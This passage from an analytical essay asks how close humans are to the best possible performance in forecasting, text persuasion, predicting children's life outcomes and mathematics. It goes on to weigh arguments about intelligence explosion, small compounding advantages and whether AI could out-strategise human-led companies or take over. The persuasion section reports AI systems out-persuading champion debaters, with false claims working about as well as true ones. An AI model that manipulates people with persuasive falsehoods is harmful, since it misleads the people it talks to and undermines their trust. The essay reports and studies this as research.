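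Alexander then tries to estimate the highest achievable score on a scale where the average person scores 0, professional forecasters about 35, the best human team 40 to 50, and perfect foresight 100. If AI improves on people by as much as markets improved on simple models, he gets a maximum of 56. If human forecasters are as far from the limit as human chess champions, he gets 85. He warns that these are rough guesses, and the range includes both a modest advantage over people and a large one.

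The practical difference may look small even at the top of this range. Suppose professional forecasters have settled on a 50 per cent chance for an event that will happen. Alexander estimates that a forecaster with a score of 56 would on average say 54 per cent, and one with a score of 85 would say 62 per cent.

The mistakes that AI forecasters still make are better evidence of room for improvement. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville notes that they can't read some web pages that people can, are sometimes overconfident and miss connections that others would make. Some of these faults should be fairly easy to fix. If a system does about as well as the best people despite making avoidable mistakes, both the system and those people must be below the limit. How far below depends on how much the mistakes reduce its accuracy, which nobody has measured.

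People may also still be better than AI systems at less familiar kinds of question, such as how a particular election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander reports that researchers told him AI systems were probably still worse than top superforecasters at such conditional questions in November 2026.

### What disagreement shows about individual forecasters

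We can find some avoidable error without knowing any true probabilities. Suppose two people with the same information give an event probabilities of 0.4 and 0.8, so they can't both be right. If the true probability is 0.6, each can expect to score 0.28, while their average forecast would score 0.24. Whatever the true probability is, the average forecast's score will be lower than the two people's mean score by exactly 0.04, the variance of their forecasts.

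The same calculation applies to one person who answers 0.4 on Monday and 0.8 on Tuesday though nothing has changed. On average, that person's forecasts are at least 0.04 points worse than the best possible ones, so inconsistency sets a minimum for a person's headroom. Ville Satopää and colleagues found in 2021 that when training or teamwork made forecasters more accurate in Tetlock's tournaments, a consistent part of the improvement came from reducing this random variation.

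Averaging doesn't correct mistakes that everyone shares. If the two people had said 0.7 and 0.9 and the true probability was 0.6, their average of 0.8 would still be much too high. Adding poor forecasters also does little good. In the spring tournament, the best bot scored −4.51 on its own against the professionals, and teams of two to ten bots scored about −2, but larger teams did worse. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

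The human-proximity premise is therefore false of most individual forecasters, since they could improve by averaging their answers with those of equally good colleagues. Sotala had already used superforecasters' results to show that ordinary forecasters are well below the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor avoid this problem by making their prediction mainly about teams. ForecastBench's human score also comes from a group, as it uses the median of several superforecasters. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* complained that this is unfair to a single AI model, because a crowd's median is usually more accurate than any of its members.

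The complaint matters less when a machine can combine several of its own answers. The developer of GreeneiBot2, which won the spring bot tournament, says it combines several runs. Running a program ten times costs far less than hiring ten professionals. But averaging doesn't show how many mistakes the best team's members share, so we still don't know how much better than that team it is possible to do.

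### Can people still out-argue machines?

The evidence on persuasion is much less favourable to the premise. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in rating with the change after a chat unrelated to politics.

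The human persuaders included debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the proposals, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. Another group was the most persuasive of 1,154 ordinary people, selected through a tournament. There were also professional canvassers from a fundraising company, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

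| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They then wrote longer messages with more factual claims, but their improvement was not statistically significant. The researchers also estimated each person's persuasiveness, and none of the 318 estimates was above the AI's average.

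The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It replied in under a second with 294 words on average, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When it had to write messages of human length at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed people's minds more, and false claims seemed to work about as well as true ones.

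The best human persuaders apparently lacked speed, which contradicts Narayanan and Kapoor's reason for expecting little headroom. They thought that speed gives machines an advantage in chess but rarely elsewhere, and a conversation about policy does not look like a task for fast calculation. Under human conditions, the AI and the champion debaters tied, which suggests that the AI's individual messages were no more persuasive than a champion's. The experiment therefore found no headroom in that slower version of the task.

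However, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted only that AI would not be much better at getting people to act *against their own self-interest*, and these experiments do not test that. Changing a rating doesn't require people to give anything up. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21.3 pence compared with an unrelated chat, and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence. But persuading someone to give up a pound for children is very different from persuading them to hand over their savings, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed a similar test with £20 because people often give to charity willingly.

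When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, leaving the AI with a lead of 1.5 points. The difference in donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. All the conversations were in text, so we don't know how the AI would compare with a canvasser on a doorstep.

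### Predicting how children's lives turn out

Some tasks do seem to have a low ceiling. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues described in 2020, researchers tried to predict six outcomes at age 15 for children from several thousand American families. The outcomes included school grades, material hardship and whether the family had faced eviction. The researchers had data from birth to age nine, with nearly 13,000 variables per family, drawn from interviews with parents, tests of the children and other sources.

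In all, 160 teams submitted valid predictions, and many used machine learning. The organisers measured accuracy by R², the fraction by which a prediction reduces the squared error compared with guessing the average for everyone. The best predictions reached about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means the typical error is only about 11 per cent smaller. A simple model with four variables chosen by an expert did almost as well as the best complex models.

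The challenge is good evidence that more sophisticated methods gain little from these data. It is weaker evidence of how close people are to the limit, because no people competed as forecasters. A teacher who knew a child well might have predicted the child's grades better than any of the models, but would have had different information.

It also doesn't show that the remaining error is irreducible. The teams had outcomes for only about 2,100 families to learn from, and a program can easily find false patterns when there are six times as many variables as families. Some of the error may therefore come from having too few examples, and a larger study could reduce that part.

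Later work supports both explanations. In 2023 Germans Savcisens and colleagues trained a neural network on Danish registers that record the jobs, incomes, addresses and illnesses of millions of people. It predicted early deaths considerably better than existing methods. This doesn't overturn the challenge's results, because death is a different outcome from a child's grades, but it shows that a complex model can find useful patterns in human lives when it has enough data.

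In 2024 Ian Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the Fragile Families households. They concluded that we should expect many life outcomes to remain unpredictable even with large datasets and complex algorithms. Surveys miss some important events, and others happen after the last survey. For example, records that end when a struggling child is nine won't include a neighbour who starts helping with homework when the child is 12.

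### The unit-distance conjecture

Chance cannot excuse errors in mathematics, because it plays no part in whether a conjecture is true or false. If a proof exists and people have not found it, they have fallen short of what is possible.

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of dots on a flat sheet can be exactly one unit apart. Nine dots in a row make eight such pairs, and nine in a square grid make 12. The best arrangement makes 18. Its dots are the corners of three equilateral triangles with sides one unit long, placed so that their matching corners form triangles of the same size, tilted slightly from the first three. Each dot is then one unit from four others.

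Erdős was interested in very large numbers of dots. By choosing the spacing of a square grid carefully, he could get about

$$n^{1 + c/\log\log n}$$

pairs from n dots, where c is a constant. The exponent is above 1 but gets closer to it as n grows. He conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, and for 80 years nobody proved him right or wrong.

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* explains that the model built a grid with special symmetries in a higher-dimensional space and flattened it into two dimensions. For arbitrarily large numbers of dots, the exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount. The mathematician Will Sawin soon improved on the construction. Nobody knows the best possible arrangement, but Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William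 Trotter proved in 1984 that the exponent can't exceed 4/3.

Timothy Gowers of the University of Cambridge wrote that no earlier proof by AI had come close to the standard of a top journal. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the OpenAI model's proof the first autonomous AI result that he found exciting in itself, according to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026). OpenAI had invited both to comment. The outside experts saw only an edited version of the model's reasoning, but they could check the proof themselves.

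They disagreed more about what the proof implies about human mathematicians than about the proof itself. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard thinks people failed because they believed the conjecture was true and spent their time trying to prove it. She says the experts who examined the proof would have found a counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one. The model used existing tools, and Wood complained that it did not credit similar ideas in earlier work. Jacob Tsimerman, also at Toronto, thinks machines have more of an advantage because they can pursue difficult approaches for longer than people without getting overwhelmed.

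According to Wood, mathematicians had enough ability but chose the wrong direction. If so, they still fell short of the best possible performance, because choosing what to work on is part of doing mathematics, and a bad choice that almost a whole field makes for decades is a large, avoidable error. Litt thought the model was lucky to find a problem where experts had missed a fairly simple approach, but he guessed that such problems are not rare.

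A far more famous problem was solved six months later. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Claude's help. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified it a day later. They checked that the formal statement was the right one and ran the proof through several independent checkers, so an undetected bug in one of them matters much less. Zvi's *AI #196* reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines of code to 76,000.

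Neglect can hardly explain why the Riemann Hypothesis had gone unproved, because generations of mathematicians had tried to prove it. The proof was joint work, so Narayanan and Kapoor could count it as the achievement of a person with AI's help. But Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" and that he had not yet mastered the mathematics around the proof. Whoever deserves the credit, people without AI had not come close to the best possible performance on this problem. The AI refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, if they survive review, are another case in which most experts had expected the opposite.

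### Where the premise fails

The table compares the four domains. "Noise" means how much chance affects the outcome, and "feedback" means how people find out whether they did well.

| Domain | Noise | Feedback | Best human result | Best machine result | What is known of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World events | High for many questions | Clear, but often after months | Professional team ahead by 0.26 points a question in summer 2026, not significant | About level with that team | Above most individuals, unknown for the best teams |
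| Persuasion by text | Moderate, since people react differently | Persuaders rarely learn what changed someone's mind | 9.7 points, by coached debaters | About 14 points | At least 4 points above the best human group |
| Children's life outcomes | High with survey data | After years | No comparable forecasts | R² of about 0.2 for two outcomes and 0.05 for four | Probably low with these data, unknown with better ones |
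| Unit-distance problem | None | Anyone with the training can check a proof | Erdős's grids of 1946 | Arrangements with a larger exponent | Exponent no higher than 4/3 |

The premise that people are close to the best possible performance is refuted by the results in mathematics and, for short text conversations about policy, by those on persuasion. It has not been refuted for persuading people to harm their own interests, because nobody has tested that, or for teams of expert forecasters, because machines have so far only matched them. The Fragile Families results support a low limit on performance but don't show how close people are to it.

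People still disagree about which of these domains most resembles the rest of human work. Narayanan and Kapoor treat chess as unusual and forecasting as typical. Reeves agrees that forecasting leaves little room for improvement, but he thinks forecasting is the exception and chess is typical. He compares forecasting to Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill, so nobody can be better at it than anyone else. He expects machines to become far better than people at most other things, as they have in chess and are starting to in mathematics and programming.

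## If prediction is limited, how large can a machine's advantage be?

If Reeves is right that forecasting leaves little room for improvement, that would limit how well a machine could predict events, but not necessarily how much it could achieve. A casino can't predict where a roulette ball will land any better than its customers can, but it makes a steady profit by taking a great many bets at odds slightly in its favour. On a European wheel, for example, a bet on red loses 19 times out of 37, or about 51 per cent of the time.

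The value of a slight advantage therefore depends on how often an agent can use it. People who expect machines to gain little from such an advantage usually begin by arguing that it is hard to get better at prediction.

### Four ways to predict better

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, argues against Bostrom's version of an intelligence explosion, the runaway self-improvement that Walsh also doubted. Becoming more intelligent includes becoming better at prediction, and Benthall thinks a machine can do only so much about this by rewriting its own code. Benthall models a predictor as something that applies Bayes' rule:

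$$P(H \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(D)}$$

P(H), the *prior*, is how probable the predictor thinks a hypothesis H is before seeing the data D. P(D | H) is how probable the data would be if H were true. P(D) is the average of P(D | H) over all the hypotheses, weighted by their priors, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

A predictor can improve by applying the rule more accurately or faster, by starting from a better prior, or by getting better data. Accuracy can't improve beyond an exact calculation, and hardware limits speed. The prior is by definition what the predictor believes without evidence, so Benthall argues that the predictor has no intelligent way to change it. Only data has no upper bound, and a machine can't get new data by thinking.

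Suppose a drug causes a side effect in 20 per cent of patients. An estimate from 100 patients will typically be wrong by about four percentage points, and one from 10,000 patients by about 0.4. Thinking longer about the first 100 patients won't provide the information that data from the other 9,900 would.

Benthall's bounds are upper limits, and he doesn't show that people are near them. On large problems both people and machines have to approximate Bayes' rule, and some approximations are much better than others. The prior is also less fixed than the argument suggests. A doctor's prior about a new patient comes from earlier patients, so a machine that has learned from millions of cases can start the next one with a better prior.

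### When each improvement is harder than the last

Bostrom had proposed that intelligence I grows at a rate equal to the effort that goes into improving it, divided by how strongly the system resists improvement. Bostrom called this resistance *recalcitrance*. Benthall lets both quantities rise with intelligence:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{\alpha_o I + \beta_o}{\alpha_r I + \beta_r}$$

The numerator adds the system's own effort, α_o I, to the effort of outside researchers, β_o. The denominator is the difficulty, which starts at β_r and increases by α_r for each unit of intelligence. If α_r is zero, the difficulty is constant and intelligence grows exponentially. Otherwise, once I is large, both β terms are negligible and the rate approaches α_o/α_r, so growth becomes linear. Benthall thinks rising difficulty is plausible because a system would probably find the easiest improvements first.

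The table shows a system that starts with an intelligence of 1 and gets no outside help (α_o = 1, β_o = 0). The difficulty either stays at 10 or rises as 9 + I.

| Years | Intelligence, constant difficulty | Intelligence, rising difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| 50 | 148 | 23 |
| 100 | 22,026 | 64 |

For the first ten years the two curves are almost the same, so an observer could not tell from early growth which one to expect. Nobody has a unit for intelligence or for difficulty, so the figures illustrate only the shape of the curves.

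Linear growth would rule out an explosion, but it has no ceiling. Even if the difficulty rose with the square of intelligence, the system would eventually pass any given level. Growth stops at a ceiling in this formula only if the difficulty becomes infinite at that level. Benthall says his argument is not decisive even against an explosion.

### Would an AI run a company better?

Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), accept that AI may far surpass people in many fields, including engineering and parts of science, but don't expect it to be much better at long-range strategy, such as running a company for a decade. They argue that a sophisticated model does no better than a simple rule of thumb beyond the prediction horizon.

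Barak and Edelman add that people would have AI to help them compete. They imagine two companies, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. Both have the same tools for short-range work, so the AI-run company can gain an advantage only through strategy, where Barak and Edelman think extra intelligence helps least.

Their evidence comes from the Swedish army's tests of its recruits. Men who became doctors had scored 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees 0.85, and mayors 0.6. Barak and Edelman say that if leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent.

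In the same figures, however, scores rise with the size of the company. Chief executives of firms with 10 to 24 employees scored only 0.4 above the mean, and those with 25 to 249 scored 0.6. Running a larger company presumably involves more people and longer plans, so this pattern suggests the opposite. Neither comparison shows how a cleverer person would have done in the same job. Barak and Edelman reply that, given what executives earn, companies would already hire cleverer ones if it paid. This is a reasonable point about differences between people, but it is weak evidence about an agent far outside the human range.

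The evidence from chess is mixed on whether people with tools can keep up with machines. Barak and Edelman note that teams of a person and a program consistently beat programs alone in the 1990s and 2000s. They know of no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero, presumably because the person no longer had anything to add. An AI chief executive might also have an advantage that doesn't depend on better prediction. Genewein and colleagues suggest it could in effect talk to every employee, so the company would need fewer layers of management.

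Barak and Edelman also give a reason why machines may be slow to learn strategy. Suppose a program gets a reward only at the end of a long task, and each step has a 5 per cent chance of leading to a dead end. It will finish a 20-step task about 36 per cent of the time, but a 100-step task only about once in 170 attempts, so it rarely gets a reward to learn from. People have the same problem, since few executives get more than three or four chances to run a company for ten years.

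One reader commented under the essay that it isn't enough to show that most kinds of long-range planning gain little from intelligence, because an AI needs to be far better than people at only one kind. Another objected that scientists also make long-term plans. For example, Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, well before Grigori Perelman completed the proof. Chaotic events such as weather don't disrupt a plan for a mathematical proof, so the argument from chaos doesn't apply to mathematics. Barak and Edelman also doubted that AI would be much better than people at manipulation, but later experiments found it more persuasive than champion debaters, at least in short text conversations.

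### How much does being smarter help?

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, thinks we should ask how large a machine's advantage can be separately for every task. He compares intelligence to the pilots in an air force, where more pilots are useful only if there are planes for them to fly.

He lists five things that can hold back even a very intelligent agent. Cells, machines and people respond at their own speed. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where researchers have too few measurements to choose between their many theories. Some systems are chaotic. Laws and habits restrict what an agent can do to people or with them, and physics makes some actions impossible.

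Yet Amodei guesses that millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner could make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. He thinks more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter living things. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck.

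Some discoveries also came long after they were possible. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind the gene-editing method CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes in general. They had the data but lacked the idea. If there are many more cases like this, better reasoning could achieve a lot without new data. Benthall's division makes this possibility easy to overlook. Amodei, whose company sells AI, says himself that these are guesses.

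Amodei's later statements put more weight on what intelligence can do. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote in January 2026 that if progress continued at the same rate, AI would be better than people at "essentially everything" within a few years. That claim leaves open how much such ability would achieve. But in June he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* of "the enormous returns to intelligence in terms of power in the world".

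The two positions are compatible because they concern different goals. A slow experiment on mice delays everyone who wants to cure a disease, but someone struggling for power only needs to be ahead of rivals, who face the same delays. Amodei has, however, become more optimistic about avoiding delays even in medicine. In 2024 he mentioned simulated trials as a hopeful possibility, and by 2026 he thought AI simulation or analysis might soon replace many slow steps in drug testing. He also warned that regulators, who typically take seven to eight years over a new drug, would be unable to keep up with the number of candidates.

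Amodei's 2024 essay predicted that AI's ability to improve itself would matter less than people imagine, because of "decreasing marginal returns to intelligence". In the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, one reader asks how anyone can be confident that most of the bottlenecks limiting those returns can't be avoided. Nobody can prove that they can't, except where physics rules it out, but the reader's doubt isn't evidence that they can.

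### How small advantages add up

Suppose someone makes a series of £1 bets at even odds, with a 51 per cent chance of winning each one. After n bets the expected gain is £0.02n, and luck typically moves the result up or down by about £√n. The expected gain grows faster than the effect of luck, so it eventually becomes much larger.

| Number of bets | Expected gain | Typical effect of luck | Chance of being ahead |
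|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £0.02 | £1 | 51% |
| 100 | £2 | £10 | 54% |
| 1,000 | £20 | £32 | 73% |
| 10,000 | £200 | £100 | 98% |

Without the one-point advantage, the chance of being ahead would never exceed 50 per cent. So an agent that can barely predict anything may still be almost certain to profit if it can make enough bets. Insurance, advertising and drug screening all involve large numbers of such small decisions.

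The calculation assumes that the bets are independent, and the result is very sensitive to this assumption. If every pair of bets has a correlation of just 0.01, then 10,000 bets are only about as dependable as 99 independent ones. If a bank makes 10,000 home loans in one country, a single recession may cause thousands of them to default together.

The bets must also be of similar size. If the gambler adds one bet of £10,000 to the 10,000 small ones, the chance of being ahead falls from 98 per cent back to 51, because the large bet determines the outcome. A gambler who stakes everything on each bet will still have money after ten rounds only about once in 840 attempts. In a market, rivals who notice a profitable advantage will copy it until it disappears.

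A government deciding whether to go to war is making one very large bet, so an adviser who is right 51 per cent of the time is hardly more useful than a coin toss. But the war would involve thousands of smaller decisions about supplies, timing and repairs, and being slightly better at each of them could matter a great deal. Many of these decisions can also be corrected along the way, and correction can keep even a chaotic system on course when nobody can predict it.

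### Copies that share what they learn

*Limits to Learning*, an essay critical of the idea of superintelligence, argues that no individual can get far ahead of its culture, because useful knowledge comes from trial and error. Many Arctic explorers starved in places where the Inuit knew how to live, and being more intelligent would not have given them the knowledge to build an igloo or hunt the local animals. The essay asks whether you would rather have an IQ of 200 or all the research papers of the next fifty years. Go was an exception, because the program could practise without limit by playing itself. Elsewhere a machine would have to try things in the world and would often fail.

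This is a good argument against a lone genius, but it suggests that a large group of machines could have a big advantage. According to the essay, people surpass chimpanzees mainly because we imitate each other and keep what earlier generations learned. Machines can do this far more completely. Barak and Edelman estimate that a worker reads or hears about two million tokens (words or parts of words) a year, so a model trained on a trillion tokens has taken in as much text as a worker would in 500,000 years. A surgeon needs years to pass on only part of what they know, while a program can be copied without losing anything. Genewein and colleagues point out that the copies can even exchange the changes that learning makes to their networks.

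They add that records of another system's actions may not be enough to learn to make good decisions, partly because the records may leave out something that system knew when it acted.

Copies of a model share its mistakes as well as its knowledge. The trick that beats one copy of KataGo beats all the others. Similarly, if a forecaster has a blind spot, a million copies of it will be wrong about the same events. Because their errors are highly correlated, a million of their bets may give little more advantage than one.

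### When experiments set the pace

Suppose a research project takes ten years, and scientists spend six of them thinking and four waiting for experiments to finish. An AI that thinks a hundred times as fast would finish the project in just over four years. Thinking even faster would not bring the total below four years, so faster thinking can make the project at most 2.5 times as fast.

To do better, the AI has to spend less time waiting. Suppose one of 1,000 batches of a medicine contains harmful bacteria, and a test takes a week because the bacteria have to grow. The laboratory has ten dishes. A technician who tests ten batches a week will take about a year on average to find the contaminated one. The technician could instead find it in ten weeks by putting a drop from each of 500 batches into one dish, seeing whether anything grows, and then repeating the test on half of the remaining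 suspect batches each week.

The best method takes one week. Number the batches from 0 to 999 and write each number in binary, as ten digits that are each 0 or 1. The first dish gets a drop from every batch whose first digit is 1, the second from every batch whose second digit is 1, and so on. After a week, the dishes in which bacteria have grown spell out the number of the bad batch. No intelligence could get the answer sooner with this test, but choosing the right experiment has reduced a year to a week. (In practice some tests would give wrong results, so the laboratory would need more dishes.)

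Running experiments at the same time helps in a similar way. If 100 projects each need five one-year experiments in a row, a laboratory that does one experiment at a time will take 500 years, and 100 laboratories will take five. Adding more laboratories wouldn't shorten this further. This is roughly why Amodei thinks biologists could make a century of progress in five to ten years but is very sceptical that they could do it in one. Running experiments at the same time also requires physical laboratories, which can't be copied like a program.

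In 2025 Ali Ghareeb and colleagues at FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation, described Robin, an AI system that had to wait for people to do its laboratory work. Robin looked for a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Drawing on published research, it proposed helping certain cells in the retina clear away waste, and it chose drugs that might do this. People tested the drugs on cells in dishes, and Robin analysed the results and chose a second set. One of these, ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribed for glaucoma, worked better than anything in the first set. FutureHouse said the project took about two and a half months.

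Robin could not choose the second set of drugs until people had finished testing the first, so faster reasoning would have saved little time. Choosing ripasudil in the first round would have saved much more, but it would still not have shown whether the drug protects patients' sight. The disease progresses slowly, so a trial to find out could take years, whether a person or a machine had proposed the drug.

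### What each side would have to show

Researchers could test how much intelligence reduces the need for experiments by giving a series of increasingly capable systems the same kind of problem and the same laboratory. If the stronger systems need about as many experiments as the weaker ones, Benthall is right that data is what matters, and progress will depend on how fast laboratories can work. If they need a tenth as many, Amodei's estimates become much more plausible. Counting promising ideas would not settle this, since a system can produce more ideas than anyone has time to test.

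Someone who expects small advantages to add up would need a long record of real decisions, with results measured after costs. The decisions would have to be varied enough that a single mistake could not undermine them all, so ten thousand successful trades in a rising market would be weak evidence.

Testing Barak and Edelman's claim would require comparing companies led by people with companies led by AI, where both have the same AI tools. The results would support the claim only if the human-led companies kept up for years and in many industries. A few examples would not be enough, because luck has a large effect on any one company, and there are far fewer companies than roulette bets over which it could average out.
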